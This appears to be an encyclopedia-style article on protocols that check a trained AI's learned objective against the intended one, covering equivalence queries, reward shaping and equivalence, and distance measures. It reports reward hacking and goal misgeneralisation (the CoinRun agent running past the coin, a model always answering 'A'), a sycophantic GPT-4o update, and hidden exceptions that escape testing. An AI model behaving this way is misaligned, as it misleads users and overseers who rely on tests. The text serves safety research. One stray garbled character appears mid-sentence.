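# Counterexample-or-concede protocols for checking a learned objective against the intended one

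## The exchange: propose an objective, then show a counterexample or accept it

Counterexample-or-concede protocols check whether a trained AI system pursues the objective that people meant it to pursue. Anyone who doubts that it does must either produce a concrete input on which the system's objective and the intended one differ, or accept that the two are equivalent. The term is not an established name and covers a family of procedures. The ideas come from computational learning theory (the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from which data), software testing and, more recently, AI safety research.

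The doubt is reasonable because developers do not write objectives into modern AI systems line by line. They reward a system for good results on many examples, and training settles on some way of behaving that earns the reward. The *intended objective* is what the overseer wants the system to pursue, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *learned objective* is what the trained system actually pursues. It is sometimes an explicit reward function, a formula that scores each outcome, but more often it is only a disposition that shows in behaviour. The two objectives can agree on every training example and still differ elsewhere.

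### The moves

A developer proposes a learned objective by claiming that it is the intended one. The *overseer*, who may be a person, a team or a program, then looks for a *counterexample* (also called a distinguishing input), which is an input on which the two objectives call for different verdicts or actions. If the overseer finds one, the developer revises the system and proposes again. The *query budget* is the largest number of queries the overseer may use. If it runs out before the overseer finds a counterexample, the overseer must concede that the objectives are equivalent, which is called *acceptance*.

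*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same exchange, repeated in rounds. A learner proposes a hypothesis, and the environment either accepts it or rejects it and returns an input on which it is wrong. The environment must accept a correct hypothesis but may also accept an incorrect one, so acceptance means only that the hypothesis was "deemed sufficient". One of the paper's environments checks a fixed sequence of inputs, returns the first on which the hypothesis is wrong, and accepts if there is none. This is a fair model of an overseer with a test suite, whose acceptance is informative only to the extent that the的 suite contains inputs that would expose a wrong hypothesis.

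### Two kinds of question

Learning theorists distinguish two kinds of query. In an *equivalence query*, the asker proposes a complete hypothesis, and the answer is either "yes" or a counterexample. In a *membership query*, the asker picks one input and asks for the correct answer on it.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, illustrated the difference with poker. The learner has to learn the set of all ordered pairs of five-card hands in which the first hand beats the second. A learner who knows nothing about poker can make a membership query, which asks whether a particular pair is in the set. For example, does 2♠ 10♥ Q♥ 2♦ 5♣ beat J♠ 3♥ 4♥ J♥ 2♣? The answer is no, because a pair of twos loses to a pair of jacks. This answer gives the learner one bit of information.

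In an equivalence query, the learner instead proposes a whole rule, such as "the first hand wins exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value." This rule is wrong, so the teacher must answer with a pair of hands that is a counterexample. The first hand can satisfy the rule and lose, as the twos do against the jacks, or it can fail to satisfy the rule and win. For example, 2♠ 10♥ Q♥ 3♦ 5♣ beats 7♠ 3♥ 4♥ J♥ 2♣ because neither hand has cards of equal value and the queen is higher than the jack.

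The twos and jacks appear in both kinds of query, but the asker has to think of them in a membership query, while the answerer has to in an equivalence query. The answerer has the whole space of hands to search and may return any counterexample, so a good learning method has to cope with whichever one comes back.

An overseer who must object or accept is answering an equivalence query and has the harder role. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer such queries correctly, and suggested drawing cases at random, checking each one, and answering "yes" if all of them are right. Most real overseers do something similar. They check many individual cases instead of answering the one large question, so their "yes" means only that they have found no counterexample so far. Even individual cases can be awkward to present. In Angluin's example of tumour diagnosis,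 a program would have to fabricate a convincing X-ray before an expert could judge some combination of features.

### Who plays

The proposal and the overseer can take quite different forms. In Ehud Shapiro's debugger for the programming language Prolog, which Angluin describes, the proposal is the current program and the overseer is the programmer, who has the correct behaviour in mind. The programmer points out a wrong result, and the debugger asks small yes-or-no questions (is 3 a member of the list [1, 2]?) until it has located the faulty part. Braverman and colleagues consider a newer case, in which the proposal is a deployed language model and its users object by flagging bad responses, typically without supplying better ones. The overseer can also be a program. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses one to search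 for game levels on which an agent falls as far short as possible of the best achievable result.

In Angluin's theory, the teacher knows the truth and can read the learner's hypothesis, which is an explicit rule. The overseer of a neural network usually has neither advantage in full. The intended objective may exist only as an ability to judge cases as they come up, and nobody can simply read the learned objective from the network, so the overseer has to run the system and watch what it does.

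### What an average leaves out

Developers usually report a trained system's average score on a large test set. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses an example from self-driving cars to explain how this average can mislead. Two models are trained to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts human steering on wide roads slightly better than model B, but does worse when a rare hazard appears. Because wide roads are more common than hazards, model A can get the better average while being catastrophically worse where it matters most. In a counterexample protocol, good performance on wide roads can't offset a failure on a hazard, so one hazard that model A handles wrongly is enough to reject it.

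Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this point exact using a true goal and a proxy goal, which is a different goal that mostly rewards the same behaviour. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every way of playing that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one, and distinguishing otherwise. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training. An agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training only gets within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can pass as fully trained.

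Unlike counterexamples, averages show how often a system fails. A strict protocol rejects a system whether it fails on one input in a million or on every second input.

Taking objections seriously does not always help either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and within days the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed this against the evaluation and trial results and launched, which it later called the wrong decision. The episode gives at most partial support for trusting individual objections over averages. By OpenAI's account, the testers had only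 a feeling and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, so a strict rule of "show an input or accept" would probably have let the update through as well.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case of two objectives that coincide in training. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

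On those levels, "fetch the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earn the same reward, so even a million more levels of the same kind would not have separated them. The researchers created distinguishing inputs by moving the coin to random reachable places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles as well as before.

Not every level with a moved coin works as a counterexample, because an agent that merely runs right will pick up any coin on its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude baseline that only ever moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is little evidence that it was pursuing the coin. The team also used its own proprietary method, in which a human picked the correct reward out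 of two candidates, to train an agent that reached 71.70%. The agent with the right objective thus scored less than thirteen points higher than the agent with the wrong one. Watching a single level is far more informative, because the ordinary agent can be seen jumping against the right-hand wall over and over, with the coin in plain view behind it.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of objectives considered possible before any queries. For CoinRun, suppose it contains three: fetch the coin, go to the end wall, and keep moving right. The *version space* is the subset that agrees with every answer so far. After training, it still contains all three. A level with the coin off the route eliminates "fetch the coin", because the agent runs past the coin. To separate the remaining two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached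 the wall, which leaves "keep moving right".

If the agent had fetched the out-of-the-way coin instead, that one level would have eliminated both rivals. It would have been a *certificate*, a finite set of inputs whose answers rule out every rival in the hypothesis class. But the experimenters chose the class, and a certificate may not rule out objectives they left out. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that an objective nobody listed might explain the same behaviour.

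Even in this small agent, it is not obvious where to look for the learned objective. The training method uses an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. But the actor ran straight through the wall, so inferring the objective from the critic would have led to the wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour.

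Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, but somebody first had to suspect that the coin's position was the problem.

The experiment is now a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to illustrate the term. Later studies have varied the design. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 maze agents on 276 pairings of objects to see which object each agent would go for. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, so that solving the problem and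 choosing A earned the same reward. They then shuffled the options. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly what guessing would give, while the same model trained on shuffled options got 67% right. In some of its written solutions, the model trained with A always correct reached the right number and still chose A. Several larger models kept solving the problems after the same biased training. When two objectives earn the same reward in training, a model may learn either one, and we can't tell which from its training score.

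### A delivery robot with one possible exception

In CoinRun, a curious person might think within minutes of moving the coin. A counterexample is harder to find when nothing suggests where to look. In an invented example, a delivery robot sees the world through 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining, whether the gate is open, and whether there is a dog in the yard. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. In each one, the robot either hands over the parcel or keeps it, and an overseer who is shown the situation can tell which is right. The robot behaves as intended in every situation except perhaps one, where it does the opposite. A *hidden exception* is a rare condition like this, under which an otherwise well-behaved system does something else. The robot's behaviour elsewhere gives no clue to where the exception is, or whether there is one.

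The hypothesis class has 1,048,577 members, made up of one flawless robot and one flawed robot for each situation that could be the exception. Each flawed robot fails in only one situation, so its average score is above 99.9999%. Each test that the robot passes removes just one flawed robot from the version space. Testing every situation would take two years at one test a minute, day and night. Angluin used almost the same class, with strings of zeros and ones in place of dogs and gates, to show how many queries a learner may need in the worst case.

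Suppose the overseer tries 1,000 different situations, finds nothing wrong and accepts. This outcome has three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

A counterexample may not exist, depending on what counts as a difference between two objectives and which inputs are considered. The CoinRun training levels contained none, although the agent had the wrong objective.

The overseer may have missed a counterexample. After 1,000 tests, 1,047,576 of the robot's situations remain untried. The value of the acceptance depends on how the overseer chose the 1,000 tests and on what else is known about the robot.

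The overseer may also have seen the counterexample without recognising it. The robot example rules this out by assuming that the overseer always knows the right action, but real overseers often don't. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have the same reports and no measurement of sunshine. Asked about sunshine, an honest system would give its own best guess, while another system might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest system, even if all the training feedback is correct. On a day when the two answers differ, the developers could see the counterexample and mark it as correct.

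## What makes two objectives equivalent

The parties must agree on what counts as a difference between two objectives before an overseer can object. Researchers compare reward functions using several notions of equivalence, and an input that refutes equivalence under a strict notion may not refute it under a looser one.

Most of this research uses the same simple model, in which an agent in some *state* picks an *action* that leads, perhaps by chance, to a next state. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step from state s, by action a, to state s′. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it lies in the future. An *optimal policy* has the highest value. The *environment* is everything except the reward: the states, the actions, the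 probability of each next state given the current state and action, and where the agent starts.

### Rewards that differ only in their numbers

Under the strictest definition, two objectives are equivalent only if they assign the same reward to every step, so a single step where the rewards differ is a counterexample. This definition is too strict to be useful because doubling every reward produces a counterexample even though the best policy stays the same.

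Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family of harmless changes. Give every state s any number Φ(s), its *potential*. To each step, add the discounted potential of the state it enters and subtract the potential of the state it leaves. This is *potential-based shaping*. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, combine it with multiplication by a positive number λ and treat two rewards as equivalent if

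R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In an invented example with three states, a van starts at a depot and has to deliver an order to a house. It can drive there directly with an incomplete order, or first stop at a shop for the missing item. Let γ be 0.5 and λ be 1, and let the potentials be 2 for the depot, 6 for the shop and 0 for the house, where the trip ends.

| Step | Old reward | Shaping term | New reward |
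|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to shop | 0 | 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Shop to house | 10 | 0.5 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |
| Depot to house | 4 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |

Under the old reward, the route through the shop is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the direct route is worth 4. Under the new reward, the shop route is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the direct route is worth 2. Both routes lose 2, the potential of the depot, so the shop route is still better by 1. Any other route would lose the same amount, because the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every route because the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

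If a task never ends, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. In a task that ends, a longer route receives the constant more times, so adding it can change the best policy. Taking 3 points off every step of the van's original rewards would make the direct route better.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change may make a bad policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal worth 100. Suppose we add 3 points for each move in the right direction to speed up learning. A move forward and a move back now gain 2 − 1 = 1 point in total instead of losing 2, so the bicycle scores highest by going back and forth forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards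 the goal, a move back loses 3 extra points and the round trip loses 2 again. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) saw a similar problem when they rewarded a cycling agent for driving towards a goal without punishing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

Under this notion of equivalence, a single difference in reward values does not show that two objectives differ. Two complete routes from the same start can be a counterexample if one earns more than the other under the first reward and less under the second, because neither shaping nor scaling by a positive λ can reverse that order. Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, therefore treats an objective as a class of equivalent reward functions.

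### One environment or all of them

Rewards related by the formula have the same optimal policies in all environments that share the same states, actions and discount factor. Having the same optimal policies in one environment is a much weaker condition.

Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Suppose A is handing a parcel to the customer, B is leaving it with a neighbour and C is leaving it in the rain. While the customer is at home, both objectives send the robot to the customer, so its deliveries don't show which objective it has. When the customer is out, the robot leaves the parcel in the rain instead of with the neighbour. If the claim is that the objectives are equivalent in all environments, the overseer can offer the customer's absence as a counterexample. If the claim covers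 only the environment in which the customer is always at home, the overseer needs a state in that environment where some action is optimal under only one of the two rewards, and such a state may not exist.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) characterises exactly which reward functions have the same optimal policies in a given environment. To construct an equivalent reward, one can choose any value for each state, then set the rewards so that the originally optimal actions achieve those values on average and all other actions fall short by any amount. Optimal behaviour therefore shows which actions are best but not how bad the others are. For example, an expert driver avoids both scratching the car and hitting a pedestrian, so a reward that treats the scratch as worse may still fit everything the driver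 does.

Equivalent rewards can differ even more when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a shortcut leads to a dry road or a flooded one with equal probability. One reward gives 10 for the dry road and 0 for the flooded one, and another gives −100 for the dry road and 110 for the flooded one. Both average 5, so the shortcut is equally attractive under either. If the probability of a dry road rises to 0.9, the averages become 9 and −79. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities in the new environment differ from the old ones, a reward that was indistinguishable from the true one can have any expected values. The result relies on rewards that depend on where a step leads.

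*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a reward learned from several environments carries over to new ones if the training environments differ enough, meaning that their tables of transition probabilities are linearly independent. The reward need not be fully determined to carry over.

Amin, Jiang and Singh use a stricter notion of equivalence in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In their setting, a person has lasting concerns, written as a reward θ on states, and each task adds its own reward R. For a self-driving car, θ might stand for courtesy towards other drivers and R for parking successfully. They call θ and θ′ *behaviourally equivalent* if θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies in every environment and for every R. By their Proposition 1, this holds only if θ and θ′ differ by the same constant in every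 state.

One half of the proof is short. Amin and colleagues scale values so that the discounted shares of time a policy spends in each state add up to 1. If θ is higher than θ′ by a constant c in every state, every policy's value is also higher by c, so the same policies are optimal under both.

For the other half, suppose that the difference between θ and θ′ is not constant. Choose the task reward R = −θ′. The total under θ′ is then zero in every state, so every policy is optimal. The total under θ is θ − θ′, which is lower in some state i than in some state j. Build an environment in which an agent in j can never leave, and an agent in i can either stay or go to j. Staying in i is optimal under θ′ but not under θ, so the two are not equivalent.

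The proof also shows how to construct a counterexample, but the overseer must know θ′ to cancel it and must be free to set the task and the environment.

Under this notion, even doubling a reward produces an objective that isn't equivalent to the original. Suppose that boxing in another car loses 4 points under the intended reward and 2 under the learned one. With no other reward, a car following either objective avoids doing it. If a parking task adds 3 points for squeezing into a space that boxes in another car, the total is −1 under the intended reward and +1 under the learned one, so only the car with the learned reward parks there.

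### Equivalence in one direction, and within a tolerance

An overseer usually needs the two objectives to match in only one direction. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) count a robot with reward R′ as aligned with a human whose reward is R if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R, written OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R). The converse need not hold. If the human doesn't care whether a van takes the north or south road, a robot that always takes the north road is aligned. If the human prefers one road and the robot is indifferent, the robot is not aligned, because it might take the other.

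A robot whose reward is zero everywhere is a hard case. Every policy is optimal for it, including the one the human likes best, so it may behave perfectly for as long as anyone watches. If the condition required the human's optimal policies to be optimal for the robot, this robot would always pass. Brown and colleagues instead require the robot's optimal policies to be optimal for the human, so it fails unless the human is also indifferent between all policies. The counterexample is an action that is optimal under R′ but not under R, whether or not the robot ever takes it. Since the robot's behaviour need not reveal such an action, some of the tests built on this condition use queries about rewards or preferences instead.

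The loosest notion of equivalence allows a small loss in value. Brown and colleagues call a policy ε-value aligned in an environment if, from every state, its value under the human's reward is within ε of the best possible. A counterexample is a state from which the policy loses more than ε. Amin and colleagues also tolerate a loss of up to ε, but they average the loss over the starting states.

Averaging can let a hidden exception pass. Suppose that the flawed delivery robot meets all its situations equally often, that a wrong decision loses 1 point, and that ε is 0.001. The robot passes easily on average, but its one bad situation is a counterexample under Brown and colleagues' definition.

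### What the data can settle, and how far apart two rewards are

A reward is *partially identifiable* if several rewards would fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues point out that any of these rewards is safe to use if they all lead to the same result for the purpose at hand, such as the same optimal policy.

How precisely the data can determine the reward depends on the kind of question people answer. Suppose they compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour and say which is better. If they never make mistakes, their answers reveal only the order of the options, which may not be enough when outcomes depend on chance. Outcomes worth 10, 6 and 0 have the same order as outcomes worth 10, 4 and 0, but a coin toss between the best and the worst is worth 5, which is less than the middle outcome in the first case and more in the second. People who make mistakes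 can be more informative. If they err more often when the two stretches are close in value, exactly as a standard model of noisy choice assumes, their error rates reveal the size of each difference. With unlimited data, this determines the reward for every step that can occur. Real people are unlikely to fit the model so exactly, and Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on it.

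Newer work mostly extends these results. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that with infinite sets of states and actions, behaviour in a fixed environment still determines the reward only up to shaping and changes on events of probability zero. The basic reason, given in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), is that two rewards that lead to the same behaviour produce the same data, so no estimation method can tell them apart. For games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims to recover only a reward that preserves the players' strategic behaviour, rather than the exact reward, but even this can be impossible when the data come from one fixed pair of policies.

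Gleave and colleagues proposed measuring how far apart two rewards are with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form that removes any shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance D is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1.

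Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent optimising the wrong reward loses at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), even in an untested environment. D is the distance between the two rewards, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards, and K is large if the agent often takes steps that the chosen distribution rarely includes. But if every reward is 1 or −1, no agent can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when D is below 1/8, and a large K lowers that threshold further.

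In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that EPIC does not bound the loss as a share of the most that could be lost, which is the gap between the best and the worst policy. Their STARC distances also ignore differences in reward that cancel out on average over random outcomes, as with the dry and flooded roads. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. This condition is stricter than having the same optimal policies, and it suits agents whose training stops short of the optimum. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a given environment, the distance is small if and only if the worst possible loss is small. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

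The estimated distance between two equivalent rewards can be far from zero. In Reacher, a simulated task of moving an arm to a target, the team compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The estimate for the opposite reward was about 1.7, so the estimates could still rank the candidates but could not certify that any two were equivalent. Both EPIC and STARC also need the intended reward, or a good substitute, in explicit form, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks.

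### Telling the goal from the planner

Anyone who infers a reward from behaviour has to assume something about how well the agent pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine inference without such an assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

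The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin could be a competent agent whose goal is to move right, an incompetent agent whose goal is the coin, or an agent whose goal is to move left and whose planner always picks the worst action. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour the same on every level, so testing more levels would not distinguish the first explanation from the third.

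Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a policy would not pick out a sensible account of a human's wishes and biases. Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward, and they measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Any pair that explains a policy contains the information needed to produce that policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Several implausible pairs come close to this minimum. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always produces the observed policy. Another combines a planner that maximizes immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the agent already does. They argue that a sensible account takes a longer program, and that its reverse, in which the human wants the opposite and plans against those wants, takes a program of about the same length. The argument assumes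 a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that nobody has settled what that means.

One proposed solution is to add assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but people seem to share some already, since they judge one another irrational and often agree on those judgments.

A critic might say that the argument proves too much, because physics faces the same problem and still succeeds. Physicists divide the history of the world into laws and starting conditions, and one could invent short, silly divisions, such as a "law" that lists everything that happens. The comparison suggests that the problem is not special to goals, but it doesn't show how to pick the right pair. There may also be less of a fact to find than in physics if people have no definite reward in their heads.

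The problem for an overseer depends on the form the learned objective takes. If it is an explicit reward function, the developers can read it and choose the planner themselves, so the ambiguity remains only if they inferred the intended objective from human behaviour. If the learned objective can only be inferred from the system's behaviour, two explanations that predict the same actions everywhere are equivalent for the system as it stands. They may predict different actions once the system becomes more capable. Further training could make a clumsy coin-seeker better at reaching coins, while an agent with the objective of moving right would just move right faster.

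### No explicit reward, and no fixed intention

Language models usually have no explicit reward function to compare with the intended objective. The definition of ε-value alignment avoids this problem because it uses only the human's reward and the system's policy. For a language model, a counterexample is a conversation where the value of the model's replies from that point on is more than ε below that of the best available replies. The overseer still has to be able to estimate the value of the replies.

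One can also construct a reward from the model's behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers agents that choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, and uses the logarithm of those probabilities as a stand-in for the reward. The same can be done with language models, since they assign probabilities to words. But the resulting reward resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever the agent does anyway, and the overseer learns nothing from it that the probabilities did not already show.

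The intended objective can be just as hard to identify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that human values do not define a single, stable target. People disagree about what the target should be, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change, partly because of the AI systems they use. Großmann also warns against working out the intention after seeing the results, because people can then call almost any harmful result unintended. In a counterexample protocol, the overseer could then reject any system, so the overseer has to commit to a target beforehand.

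Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that there may be no single true reward to match. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but has the switches mixed up, so no reward both looks right to the supervisor and makes the robot press the correct switch. The example works only if the reward is for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward the robot for being in the safe state, a robot that knew which switch led there would press it. The example is still a good reason not to treat a reward that someone wrote down under false beliefs as the intended objective.

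Mechergui and Sreedharan propose matching the supervisor's expectations about outcomes, such as "reach this state" or "never enter that one", which stay the same even when the supervisor is wrong about the switches. A counterexample is then a policy that is optimal under the stated reward but violates an expectation.

This does not help when people expect different things. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that a fair process produces. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that someone then has to define a fair process. For narrow tasks, Großmann accepts that people can specify a target, for example by restricting an agent to a list of approved actions.

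An overseer could also keep a set of acceptable objectives instead of choosing one, and object only when the system's action is wrong under all of them. Objecting when an action is wrong under any of them would be more cautious, but if the objectives conflict sharply enough, no system could pass. The first rule leaves some inputs undecided, as written specifications do, so accepting a system does not show that it acts correctly on those inputs. Acceptance also does not show that the system meets the new objective if people's values change.

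## Learning from counterexamples by eliminating candidate objectives

Once the parties agree on what counts as a difference, a counterexample rules out the current proposal and every other candidate objective that gives the same wrong verdict on that input. A developer who keeps track of the remaining candidates can choose each proposal so that any objection to it rules out many candidates at once. The basic results on how many objections are needed to find the intended objective concern objectives that give a yes-or-no verdict on each input. They assume that the intended objective is among the candidates, and that the overseer objects to every wrong proposal and never objects by mistake.

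### Halving the candidates

If H is the hypothesis class and the overseer has given the correct verdicts y₁, …, yₜ on the inputs x₁, …, xₜ, the version space of surviving candidates is

Vₜ = {h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to t}.

The intended objective agrees with every correct answer, so it never drops out.

Angluin describes a strategy based on majority vote. The proposal approves an input if more than half of the surviving candidates approve it, and refuses it otherwise. If the overseer objects to the verdict on some input, at least half of the survivors gave the same wrong verdict and are eliminated. After k counterexamples, at most N/2ᵏ of the N original candidates remain. At least one must remain, so k is at most log₂ N.

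Suppose a delivery robot should carry every parcel up to a certain weight and refuse heavier ones, and the limit is a whole number of grams from 0 to 1,023, giving N = 1,024 candidates. More than half of them allow a parcel of 511 grams and exactly half allow 512, so the first proposal is a limit of 511. If the overseer objects that the robot should carry a parcel of 700 grams, the 324 limits from 700 to 1,023 remain. The least helpful objection is that the robot should carry a parcel of 512 grams, which leaves 512 candidates. Even if every objection only halves the number of candidates, ten objections are enough to identify the limit.

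A developer who always proposed the lowest limit that fits the answers could need 1,023 objections, each raising the limit by one gram. Maass and Turan (1992) use nearly the same example in *Lower Bound Methods and Separation Results for On-Line Learning Models* to show that a good proposal has to do more than agree with past answers.

The bound weakens as the class of candidates grows. The robot that sees 20 yes-or-no features can meet 2²⁰ situations, and there are 2 to the power of 2²⁰ ways to assign verdicts to them. If all of these are candidates, log₂ N is 1,048,576, which is one objection for every situation.

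Angluin notes that keeping a list of the surviving candidates is infeasible for most classes, but sometimes their majority verdict has a short description. Suppose the robot should hand over the parcel exactly when a certain set of conditions holds, and each condition requires one of 20 features to be present or absent ("the gate is open", "there is no dog"). There are about 3.5 billion such rules. The developer first proposes all 40 possible conditions together. Each feature would have to be both present and absent, so the robot would never hand anything over. The overseer objects with a situation in which it should. Exactly 20 of the conditions fail in that situation, so they can't belong to the rule and the developer deletes them. Each later objection removes at least one more condition, so 21 objections are always enough. Angluin gives a method of this kind for a broader family of logical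 formulas.

### Having to propose one of the candidates

The majority vote may not be a candidate. Braverman and colleagues give rankings as an example. If the candidates are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. These majority verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking fits them all. Requiring proposals to come from the class also matches practice, because developers usually update a model by changing its parameters within a fixed architecture, which always produces another member of the same class.

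Meeting this requirement can take a very large number of queries. Suppose the robot should hand over the parcel in all but one of its 2ⁿ situations, and the developer doesn't know which one. Each candidate names a different situation as the exception. When the developer proposes situation x, an unhelpful overseer can reply that x is ordinary. This is a valid counterexample, because under the proposal the robot would keep the parcel in x, but it removes only one candidate. Angluin shows that the overseer can continue this way until one candidate is left, so the developer may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, or 1,048,575 for n = 20. Asking about single situations doesn't help, because the overseer can keep answering "ordinary", and each answer removes only one candidate.

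A developer who may propose "no exception" needs only one objection. Angluin (1990) explains in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that this proposal is the majority vote of the candidates, since all but one of them treat any given situation as ordinary. The proposal is wrong in exactly one situation, so the overseer can object only by revealing that situation. In the robot example, where the possible exception was a flaw, claiming that the robot is flawless amounts to proposing "no exception", and the only possible counterexample is the flaw.

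In *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021) work out how the requirement affects the number of objections in general. They look for sets of verdicts that no allowed proposal fits as a whole, although each small part of the set fits some candidate. "Every situation is ordinary" is such a set in the one-exception class. No candidate fits all 2ⁿ verdicts, but any 2ⁿ − 1 of them fit some candidate. An overseer can keep drawing objections from such a set, because every proposal is wrong somewhere in it. If it can take as many as K verdicts to show that no allowed proposal fits, the overseer can force at least K − 1 objections, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 here. Once the developer may propose "no exception", K falls to 2. In general, the developer need not go far outside the class, because proposing votes among a limited number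 of candidates brings the number of objections within a constant factor of the best possible. The number of candidates needed depends only on the class.

A developer can learn a ranking from few objections while proposing only rankings. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, consider an overseer who objects to a ranking by pointing to two adjacent items in the wrong order. The developer proposes the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the surviving rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. Any objection then removes at least half of the survivors. If more than half agreed with the objection, swapping the two items would bring the proposal one step closer to those survivors and one step further from the rest. That would lower the total distance, which cannot happen because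 it was already minimal. Ten items have 3,628,800 rankings, so 21 objections are enough. A developer who simply swaps each pair the overseer flags may need 45.

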